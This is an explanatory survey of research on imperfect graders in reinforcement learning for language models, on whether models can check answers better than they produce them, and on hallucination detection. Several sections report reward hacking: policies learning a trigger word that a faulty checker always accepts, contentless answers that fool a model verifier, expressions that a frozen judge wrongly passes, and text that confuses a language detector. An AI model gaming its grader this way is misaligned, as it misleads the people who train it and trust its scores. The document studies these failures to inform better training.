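Even a grader that compares answers to the reference perfectly will give the wrong result if the reference is wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a numerical answer worked out by an expert. They first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems. When they consulted the experts, they found that in all but one of these cases the expert's solution contained a subtle error and Astra was right, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50. Training against the original answer key would have penalized correct answers to the problems the experts got wrong and rewarded only answers that matched the experts' wrong ones.

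Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve, because a strong model makes few mistakes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an audit of 98 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, on which a model's answers had been marked wrong. According to the audit, the benchmark was at fault on 86 questions, the grader on 4 and the model on 8. A grader's wrong rejections also matter more as the model improves. If a model is right 95% of the time, and the grader rejects a tenth of its right answers and all of its wrong ones, about two thirds of the rejected answers are right.

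Language models used as verifiers are less predictable than rules or tests. The one in the table above accepts too many wrong answers, whereas another in Gupta and Joshi's survey has a false positive rate of only 2.0% but rejects 39.2% of right answers. Error rates also depend on which model wrote the answers. One verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. With the strong model, its false positive rate was therefore 83%, so $J$ would be above zero only if it rejected fewer than 17% of right answers. Strong models make mistakes that are harder to spot, so a verifier that is good enough at the start of training may not be good enough later.

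### How much random error training survives

Several groups have trained models on correct rewards after randomly flipping some of them. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a model with 8 billion parameters, in which the rewards for all the answers in a group were flipped together. In GRPO, this reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a flip rate of 10%, a tenth of the updates point in exactly the wrong direction.

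| Share of groups flipped | $J$ | Validation reward late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.355 |

The reward barely changes until $J$ is close to zero and then drops sharply, much as the theory predicts. The individual runs varied enough that moderate noise could lower the reward by a few points more than measured.

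Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found a similar tolerance in mathematics. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from about 5% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. It failed to learn when half the questions had flipped rewards. But Gupta and Joshi report that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with only 30% flipped. $J$ was still 0.4 at that rate, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

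The likely reason for the difference is that Qwen had less to learn. Lv and colleagues also trained it with a reward for using stock phrases typical of careful reasoning, regardless of its answer. It still peaked at 70.21%, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space to answer. They conclude that Qwen could already solve most of these problems after pretraining, and that reinforcement learning mainly taught it to approach them in the right style, which a reward can do without being accurate.

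Qwen models may also have been trained on the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the model above, could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could complete only 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. The 72.02% result is therefore weak evidence that a grader with a 40% error rate could teach a model something new.

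In experiments with actual model graders, training tolerated fewer errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse, while judges with 92% or more improved it. In Lv and colleagues' experiments on general requests for help, a reward model with 75% accuracy trained the policy almost as well as one with 85%, but one with 65% was clearly worse. No single threshold fits both results. Accuracy doesn't reflect how hard the problems are or, more importantly, whether the errors are random.

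### Errors that the policy can learn to exploit

Random grading errors tend to cancel out. If a grader accepts a wrong answer by chance, the policy learns nothing that would help it get the next wrong answer accepted. A systematic error depends on a feature of the answer, such as its format, its length or a particular word. Every answer with that feature gets the same undeserved reward, so the updates accumulate and push the policy to produce that feature more often.

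Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic grading errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check perfectly, and built specific faults into the checker. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. In one run with a systematic error, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word, right or wrong, and final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When the checker looked for a different word, final accuracy was 64.3%.

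The formula for $J$ does not predict this collapse. The faulty checker still accepted every right answer, so $b$ was zero and $J = 1-a$ could never be negative. The formula assumes that all wrong answers have the same chance of acceptance, but here the policy could learn to produce the ones that always passed.

Early in training, the policy got about 20% of the sums right, so an ordinary attempt received an average reward of 0.2, while an attempt that contained the word always received 1. GRPO therefore reinforced the word within each group. Once nearly all answers contained it, nearly all rewards were 1 and the advantages disappeared, so training no longer pushed the policy to improve its arithmetic or to drop the word. Reward hacking usually happens this way, with the policy learning a habit that earns the reward more reliably than doing the task.

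One word ruined the policy and the other only held it back because the policy adopted the whole style of writing that went with each word, as well as the word itself. The word that ruined the policy came with a pretend calculation that ended in a made-up result, while the other came with ordinary step-by-step arithmetic.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a pattern $t$:

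$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the pattern, and $A^*_i$ is the advantage that answer $i$ would have got from a perfect checker. Among the eight answers to the restaurant problem, each right answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a pattern appears only in three of the wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −0.58. If it appears in both right answers and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.96.

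The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token patterns and found that the outcome depended mainly on the conditional advantage and on how common the pattern was at the start:

| | Common at the start | Rare at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the pattern are better than average | Accuracy stalls below its potential | The pattern spreads along with right answers, then accuracy stalls |
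| Answers with the pattern are worse than average | Accuracy collapses | The pattern dies out and does little harm |

A policy can exploit a grader's false positive if the policy already produces the trigger for that error often enough for training to reinforce it. The false positive does the most damage when its trigger tends to occur in bad answers.

A checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. In another run, the checker accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, above or below, and accuracy stalled. When the researchers made it accept near misses on one side only, it made strictly fewer mistakes, but training went worse. In their view, errors on both sides still pull the policy towards the right answer, whereas errors on one side train it to answer too high or too low.

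Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because a policy that learns to avoid them must still answer correctly to earn a reward. Egashira and colleagues trained two models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected every answer in English, and at first almost all the answers were in English. One model learned to do the arithmetic in Chinese, and the other added repetitive text that confused the language-detection software. Both still learned the arithmetic, but later than usual.

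Some false positives are systematic but not exploitable. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on a widely used set of programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that the gaps inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. Each gap was specific to one problem, so exploiting it didn't help with others. The effect of wrong reference answers is similarly limited, although they reduce accuracy more if they come from the model's own mistakes, as in majority voting.

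### When the grader is a language model

Model graders have exploitable errors even when nobody adds them deliberately. Huang, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to compare answers with a reference, and used it to recheck answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised its precision on those answers from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 steps of apparently normal training, the reward rose sharply while the policy's real performance, as judged by the much stronger GPT-4o, fell steeply. The policy had learned to give answers with no content, which the verifier accepted.

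Answers with no content are ideal for triggering false approval, since they require no knowledge and work equally well on every question. Many judges are vulnerable to them. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which one large open model approved various contentless answers 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o approved them 14.6% of the time. In another study, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the problem, because the wrong answers in those tests are real attempts at the question.

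Huang, Zeng and colleagues found similar weaknesses when they directly probed the original small verifier, before it was fine-tuned, but the policy never exploited them in training. The researchers suspect the policy was too weak to find them. If so, a run without reward hacking doesn't prove the grader is safe, because a stronger policy might exploit its weaknesses.

A verifier that gave its verdict without first writing out any reasoning was much more reliable. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more opportunity to mislead the verifier.

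An occasional reliable check can also help. Egashira and colleagues switched between the faulty checker and a perfect one during training. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten restarted most of the stalled runs, but for the collapsing run, they had to use it on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Every answer then passed the faulty checker, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the perfect one.

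## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Arguments for letting a model grade itself usually start from the idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If so, a model should grade answers better than it writes them, and training on its grades should improve its answers. Either conclusion can be false even if the claim before it is true. A check may be simple for a program but not for a language model, and accurate grades don't help a model whose answers are all equally bad.

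### The argument from computational complexity

Computer science has precise examples of problems where checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Suppose a map shows 20 towns and the roads between some of them, and the task is to find a round trip that visits every town exactly once (a Hamiltonian cycle). A program can check a proposed trip by looking up 20 roads. A program that searches for a trip by trying every order might have to go through about 60 million billion of them.

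NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution, and P is the class of those that a program can quickly solve. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists have long believed, no program can quickly find a round trip on every map that has one.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has exactly one right answer, checking can't be much harder than producing, because anyone who can produce the answer can compare it with a proposed one. Producing can be much harder than checking, since someone who can only check may have to go through exponentially many candidates. When a question has many right answers, producing one can be easier than checking. A student can write a sorting program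 in a few minutes, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. A grader in reinforcement learning has to judge whatever the policy writes, including answers that are almost right.

A model that judges answers well may still be unable to write an answer key. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that writing a specification is itself a production task, and examines how models silently omit acceptable answers when they try to list them all in advance.

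P versus NP therefore supports the first step only for tasks with an exact and fast check, which a legal memo doesn't have. It also concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so it implies nothing about any particular puzzle. And it compares the best possible programs, whereas self-evaluation depends on what one language model can do, and a language model might lose count of the towns where a correct program wouldn't.

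A network can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes training a model with 1 billion parameters on pairs of proposed round trips, one valid and one invalid. Models trained this way could learn to recognize valid trips without learning to generate them. However, they learned from correct labels, which a model that relies on its own verdicts doesn't have.

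*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the intuition to ordinary reasoning. A model has to find a chain of deductions that leads to the conclusion to produce a solution, but only has to confirm that each step follows from the last to check one. However, errors add up over a long chain. If a model wrongly objects to 2% of valid steps, it will reject about a third of valid 20-step solutions. To reject an invalid solution, it may have to notice a single bad step among 19 good ones.

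### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into something they could measure. Let $f$ be the model that writes the answers, $g$ the model that grades them, and $U(f)$ the average quality of $f$'s answers, which for right-or-wrong questions is their accuracy. The grades change how often each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ appears:

$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w_g(x, y)$$

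The weight $w_g$ depends on the grade. In the simplest case it is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, so $f_g$ is what remains of the model's answers after filtering. The generation-verification gap is the resulting change in quality:

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = U(f_g) - U(f)$$

In self-evaluation, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

Song and colleagues illustrate this with a question about how much a babysitter earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. A model answers five times and gets 10, 10, 6, 10 and 8 dollars. The right answer is 10, so its accuracy is 60%. The model then grades its own answers. It correctly accepts the first two and rejects the 6, but it wrongly rejects the third 10 and accepts the 8. Two of the three accepted answers are right, which raises accuracy to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

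This grader judged only three of the five answers correctly, which is no better than the model did at answering the question. A grader that accepted everything would also have judged three correctly, but its gap would be zero. For the gap to be positive, a model's grades have to favour right answers over wrong ones, even if it grades no more accurately than it answers.

For a single question, the gap follows from the grader's false positive rate $a$ and false negative rate $b$. If a share $s$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts a share $m$ of all answers, then

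$$\text{gap} = \frac{s(1-s)(1-a-b)}{m}$$

In the babysitting example, $s$ is 0.6, $a$ is ½, $b$ is ⅓ and $m$ is 0.6, so the gap is again 6.7 points. The gap is positive exactly when $1-a-b$ is positive, which is also the condition for training to succeed when grading errors are random.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however well it grades. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In the example, the relative gap is 6.7 out of 40 points, or about 17%.

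They name three conditions for self-improvement. The model's answers must vary in quality, because otherwise grading can't select better ones. The grades must be informative. And the update must be faithful, meaning the trained model's answers are about as good as the filtered answers it learned from. If the update loses no more than $\varepsilon$ in quality, the model improves by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

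The trained model's score alone can exaggerate how much it learned from its grades. In one experiment, two models improved by more than the gap because training had also taught them to put their answers in the required format.

### How large the gap is

Song and colleagues measured the gap for models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, all released in 2023 or 2024. For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and graded each one. The researchers tried several grading methods, such as reading the probability of the word "Correct" or having the model explain its reasoning and then give a score from 1 to 10.

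The smallest models, including Qwen-1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 billion, had a zero or negative gap on mathematics problems with nearly every way of grading, even though they solved some of the problems. With written-out grading, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used for pretraining, but the absolute gap showed no such trend because larger models also make fewer mistakes to filter out.

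Better models grade better, but they also make mistakes that are harder to find. On grade-school word problems, with grades based on the probability of "Correct", the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2 gained 4.7 points of accuracy by grading its own answers and 11.5 points when the 72-billion-parameter version graded them. The 72-billion version gained only 1.0 point when the 7-billion version graded its answers, and lost 4.1 points when the smallest version did. Both effects apply when a model grades itself, and the 72-billion version gained just 2.4 points from its own grades.

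Sudoku solutions are easy to check, although finding one is NP-hard for grids of arbitrary size. Song and colleagues used 4-by-4 grids, which a program can check by confirming that each row, column and block contains every number once. Even so, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Filtering raised accuracy from 8.8% to about 26% for Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters, but changed almost nothing for the three smaller versions. The researchers suspect that the pretraining data contained plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku. If they are right, how well a model checks answers depends on its training as well as on the difficulty of the check.

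Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers and had them grade their new ones, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. The answers also became less varied. The trained models were more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts, possibly because they rejected rare correct answers and so settled on wrong ones.

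Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this levelling off with a simple equation. They assume that the difference between a model's selected answers and its ordinary answers drives the improvement in both, and that the ordinary answers improve faster. If $G_0$ is the difference at the start and $G_\infty$ the difference at which improvement stops, then after $t$ rounds of training it is

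$$G(t) = G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-ct}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the model and the task. Each round brings the ordinary answers closer to the selected ones and leaves less for the next round to teach. Their main measure of ability is how probable a model finds its own answers, so a model that became more confident in wrong answers would also appear to improve. They report, however, that accuracy levels off in the same way.

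These measurements are from older models, and the model size at which a gap first appears has probably changed. The reason for the levelling off still applies, since a model that only filters its own answers gets no new information about which ones are right.

### Checking facts from memory

The gap nearly disappeared on factual questions. Song and colleagues tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Accuracy rose from 6.5% for the smallest model to 41.5% for the largest, but grading never raised it by as much as one percentage point.

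A completed sudoku grid contains everything needed to check it, but a claim about who taught at a certain village school in 1790 has to be checked against other information. A model without a search engine or a document can only compare the claim with the information in its memory. If that included the teacher's name, the model could have given the name in the first place, so checking a fact from memory takes the same knowledge as stating it.

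However, checking an answer may require weaker knowledge than producing one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight models 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. After each pass through the training sentences, they asked the models to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to judge proposed answers before they could give the answers. With enough repetition, most of them learned to do both, and the gap closed. The gap reopened when the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts much faster than the ability to recognize them.

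People also find it easier to recognize a name than to recall it. Checking a name may be easier for a language model partly because a yes-or-no verdict is a choice between two options, whereas producing the name requires choosing each token from the model's whole vocabulary.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.4. When asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013, the model got about half of them right. When the researchers showed it a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it graded its own answers equally well, then out of 1,000 answers it would accept 400 of the 500 right ones and 60 of the 500 wrong ones, so 87% of the answers it accepted would be right, compared with 50% of all its answers.

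The model probably wouldn't grade its own answers that well. The researchers made the wrong scores by altering the right ones, whereas a model has already given its own wrong answers a fairly high probability. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to judge their own samples more plausible, which is one reason hallucinations are hard for a model to detect. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether models could pick the right answers from among their own.

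This difference might help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no gap. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the models in that experiment had learned the facts so well that the gap had already closed. That can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest model got 59% of the questions wrong. Some of the facts may have been too unfamiliar for the models to state or recognize.

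Sometimes a model is better at stating a fact than at checking it. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented question and trained models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. The new training sentences stated the new fact without denying the old one, as real news often does. An article about a new prime minister may not mention that the previous one has left office, so a model trained on it could name the right person and still approve an answer that names the predecessor.

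### Puzzles and integrals

The premise holds much better for Countdown, which consists of puzzles like making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. Finding a solution takes some trial and error, but checking one takes only a few operations.

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. The judge was given only the final expression, so the policy could not influence it with a persuasive explanation. With the best of four judging prompts, the policy improved by about 20%, similar to its gain when a program did the grading.

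The other three prompts failed. With each of them, the judge at first rejected nearly all wrong answers, but the policy then found expressions that the judge accepted by mistake, and the rewards no longer matched the real results. The best prompt spelled out the checks more explicitly than the others. Simonds and colleagues could tell which prompts had failed because a program was also checking the answers. On a task with no such program, the four runs might have looked equally successful.

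They also tried integration, where a judge can check an answer by differentiating it. On simple integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones, but the policy still improved. They then had the model write and solve its own practice problems, again with a frozen copy as the judge. It scored 43% on the qualifying exam of the 2025 MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. They describe this as an 8% improvement that put it ahead of GPT-4o, which scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the lead is weak evidence that the model is better. The model eventually stopped improving, probably because the frozen judge was limiting it.

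A model can also improve by training on the judgments of a weaker solver. Simonds and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge a version of Qwen that already scored 50% on the exam, and that version's score rose to 67%. This is good evidence that integrals are easier to check than to solve, though it isn't self-evaluation because one model judged another.

A study by He and colleagues compared self-verification on Countdown with an entropy reward, which is a form of confidence reward, and with rewards from an oracle, a program that scored every answer correctly. They trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 4,000 puzzles. Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Unlike confidence, a self-verification verdict can depend on whether the expression equals the target.

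Around step 200 of the self-verification runs, the rewards became less accurate as the policy began to exploit the verifier. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the policy actually solved kept rising. He and colleagues take this to suggest that self-verification resists reward hacking. But the recovery may have depended on the prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of the two verification prompts they tried. A version trained to follow instructions learned with both, and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

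He et al. group self-verification with compilers and proof checkers as a source of reward independent of the model's own confidence. But the model has to do the arithmetic when it checks an answer, so the verdict depends on the model even though the rules of arithmetic don't. Self-verification also needs a carefully worded prompt, unlike a compiler.

### Choosing the best of several stories

A story can't be checked like arithmetic, but people can often recognize a good one that they could not have written. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested whether language models can too. They had a model write several stories for the same prompt and then compare every pair, which takes 28 comparisons for eight stories. They took the story that won most often as the model's choice and tested it against five other stories written for the same prompt.

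A story chosen at random would have won half the time. The model's choice won more often than that, even with only two stories to choose from, and its win rate rose with the number of stories. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained more from choosing than the 4-billion-parameter version. This matches the pattern Song and colleagues found in mathematics, where larger models had larger relative gaps.

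Motwani and colleagues also work out what the gain depends on when there are two stories. Let $d$ be the difference in quality between them, and $q$ the probability that the judge prefers the better one. The expected gain over taking one story at random is the average of

$$d\,\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If the stories differ by 10 points on a 100-point scale and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, choosing adds 2 points. A judge that recognizes only large differences is still useful, because picking the worse of two nearly equal stories lowers quality only slightly. But if training makes all the stories alike, $d$ falls to zero and even a perfect judge adds nothing. If the policy learns to write bad stories that the judge picks over better ones, $q$ falls below one half and choosing makes the results worse.

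They also prove that, in an idealized version of reinforcement learning, a small enough training step raises average quality in proportion to this gain. This supports the last step of the argument, from grading to teaching, but only while the gain remains positive for the stories the policy is currently writing. The proof does not establish whether the gain stays positive during a long training run on open-ended answers.

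A serious limitation of the best-of-several test is that another language model, GPT-5.2, decided which stories were better. The result therefore shows only that Qwen3's preferences agree with GPT-5.2's more often than chance. If both models rate ornate description more highly than readers do, a story could win for that without being any better. Human judges would be more convincing, although they would not settle every comparison either. Motwani and colleagues cite a study in which even expert readers of creative writing agreed with one another only moderately.

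## Why is it hard for a model to tell its hallucinations from its correct answers?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

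A wrong date looks just like a right one, so the model can catch the mistake only if something indicates that the date was a guess. If the model gives three different dates in three attempts, that suggests it is guessing. But a model can also learn a mistake so thoroughly that it gives the same wrong answer every time, without any such sign. Rewards that depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong add to the problem by training models to guess even when they are uncertain.

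### From generating statements to classifying them

Kalai and colleagues relate writing true statements to a simpler task, which is deciding whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half are random picks from all the plausible false statements. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the model counts as accepting a statement when it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as rejecting it otherwise. They then prove that

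$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training distribution.

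The proof treats the two kinds of test error separately. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to the test error. If the model instead rejects valid statements that make up a tenth of the training distribution, and $\delta$ is zero, then it also gives a tenth of its own probability to statements it rejects. Each rejected valid statement gets at most $1/|E|$, so if there are few valid statements, most of that tenth must go to errors.

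The bound can be very tight, as it is for a birthday that the model has never read. The model spreads its probability evenly over one true date and 364 false ones, so each date gets 1/365. This is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test. The bound is therefore $1 - 1/364$, or 99.73%, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, also rounds to 99.73%.

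Ordinary pretraining keeps $\delta$ small. It penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the training text. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by a constant would lower the penalty, and training usually finds such simple improvements.

A miscalibrated model can escape the bound. One that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it uses the phrase far more often than the training text does. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, likewise says that hallucinations are not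 inevitable, because models can abstain.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. The model's error rate on birthdays therefore depends on what share of the ones it has to produce it never read.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a number. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model. The model may have memorized every birthday it read once, but those birthdays matter here only for estimating how many others are missing.

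For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and $N$ is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and 364 wrong dates per person, the two middle terms subtract 2 percentage points. If 20% of the examples are one-off facts, a calibrated base model will therefore answer at least 18% of the questions wrongly.

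The theorem gives no useful bound for facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, and models rarely get those wrong. But they often invent references to books and articles, even though most real publications are mentioned in several places. In a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues suggest that a neural network is simply less reliable than a database at storing titles. Mistakes in counting letters also come from the model rather than the data. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found the one D. More reasoning can correct this kind of mistake, but it can't supply a fact the model has never read, such as a person's birthday.

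The theory assumes error-free training text, but real text contains mistakes that models repeat. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counts as a "fact" any statement that the source of the training text could produce, whether or not it is true. Under this definition, a model that repeats a myth from that source is not hallucinating, though it is still wrong.

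### What follows for self-evaluation

The inequality works in only one direction. A calibrated model must write many errors if its probabilities separate valid statements from false ones poorly, but a model whose probabilities separate them well may still write many errors and fail to recognize them.

Suppose a model gives half its probability to the right birthday and half to one particular wrong date. It is then tested on an equal mix of right birthdays and random wrong dates. It accepts the two dates it considers likely and rejects the other 363, so it misclassifies only 0.14% of the test. But half of the answers it generates are wrong, and it accepts all of them under the same threshold. The test uses random errors, most of which the model gives little or no probability, whereas self-evaluation requires it to detect the errors it generates itself.

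The theorem also covers only judgments based on a statement's probability. A model might have other evidence, such as whether the person's name appeared in its training data, and a prompt that asks for a verdict might bring this out. If a birthday was not in the training data, no evidence inside the model can distinguish a correct guess from a wrong one. To abstain, however, the model only needs to detect that the date was not in its training data, which is much easier and which none of these results rules out. A model that could do this reliably would avoid reinforcing many wrong guesses in training, although it would still not learn the right dates.

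### What correct examples cannot teach

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) use a game to study whether a hallucination detector can learn from true statements alone, which are easy to collect. The detector has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. An adversary secretly picks one world and presents its true statements one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but must eventually present every one. The detector can also check which statements the language model produces. After some finite time, it must settle on the correct verdict about whether the model ever produces a false statement.

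A thought experiment shows why this is hard. A museum catalogue may end at some number or go on forever, and a model claims that it has an item for every number. An adversary chooses which entries a detector sees, and has so far shown it items 1 to 500. The model is hallucinating if the catalogue ends there, but may be right if it continues. The adversary repeats these entries until the detector declares a hallucination, as it eventually must, because the catalogue might end at 500. The adversary then adds item 501 and repeats the entries until the detector declares a hallucination again. If this goes on forever, the catalogue is endless and the model was right, but the detector has wrongly declared a hallucination infinitely many times.

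Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible exactly when the detector could work out from true statements alone which world it is in. Earlier work had shown that very few collections of worlds allow this. (Their own illustration, in which each world consists of the multiples of one whole number, is actually an easy case, because the smallest number presented eventually identifies the world.)

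Labelled errors remove the difficulty. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label, true or false, it can wait for a false statement that the model produces. In the museum example, a label showing that there is no item 501 would be enough.

These results concern whether a detector can judge a whole model perfectly, given unlimited time. They don't rule out a detector that learns from true text and catches most errors in individual answers. Ordinary text also contains some labelled errors, such as a sentence that begins "Contrary to popular belief". The positive result assumes that the labels are correct, and doesn't establish how many a detector would need. In practice, true statements alone are often not enough to learn which other statements are false.

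### Three signs of a guess

Without labelled errors, a detector can look for three signs that the model is uncertain. Suppose we ask a model who taught at a certain village school in 1790, and the right answer is John Marsh.

One is the probability of the wording, which is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each token in its answer. Another is the spread of meanings across several answers to the same question. To measure it, we group answers that mean the same thing and calculate the semantic entropy:

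$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers with meaning $k$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is zero. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed this method for detecting hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024. It is aimed at what researchers call confabulations, which *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes as arbitrary answers that conflict with one another when the model is asked again. The last signal is stated confidence, a number that the model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is.

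Here are the three signals, with invented figures, for a model in three different states of knowledge:

| | Has learned the right name | Is guessing | Has learned a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers | Marsh 10 | Webb 4, Marsh 3, Cole 2, Pratt 1 | Webb 10 |
| Ways of phrasing each name | 5, equally likely | 1 | 5, equally likely |
| Probability of the likeliest wording | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
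| Semantic entropy | 0 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 40% | 95% |

The probability of the wording is misleading here because it is higher for the guess than for the learned answer. When the model has learned the name, it divides its probability among "It was John Marsh", "The teacher was John Marsh" and other phrasings. Semantic entropy depends on meaning rather than phrasing, so it correctly identifies the guess. The model's stated confidence also does, if it is accurate.

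All three signals are the same whether the name the model has learned is right or wrong. A local history website may have printed "Webb" by mistake and other sites may have copied it, or the model may have confused two villages. Either way, more samples will only repeat the name the model has learned.

An experiment by Kalai and colleagues suggests how common such errors are. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In a second condition, each model answered twice and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained otherwise.

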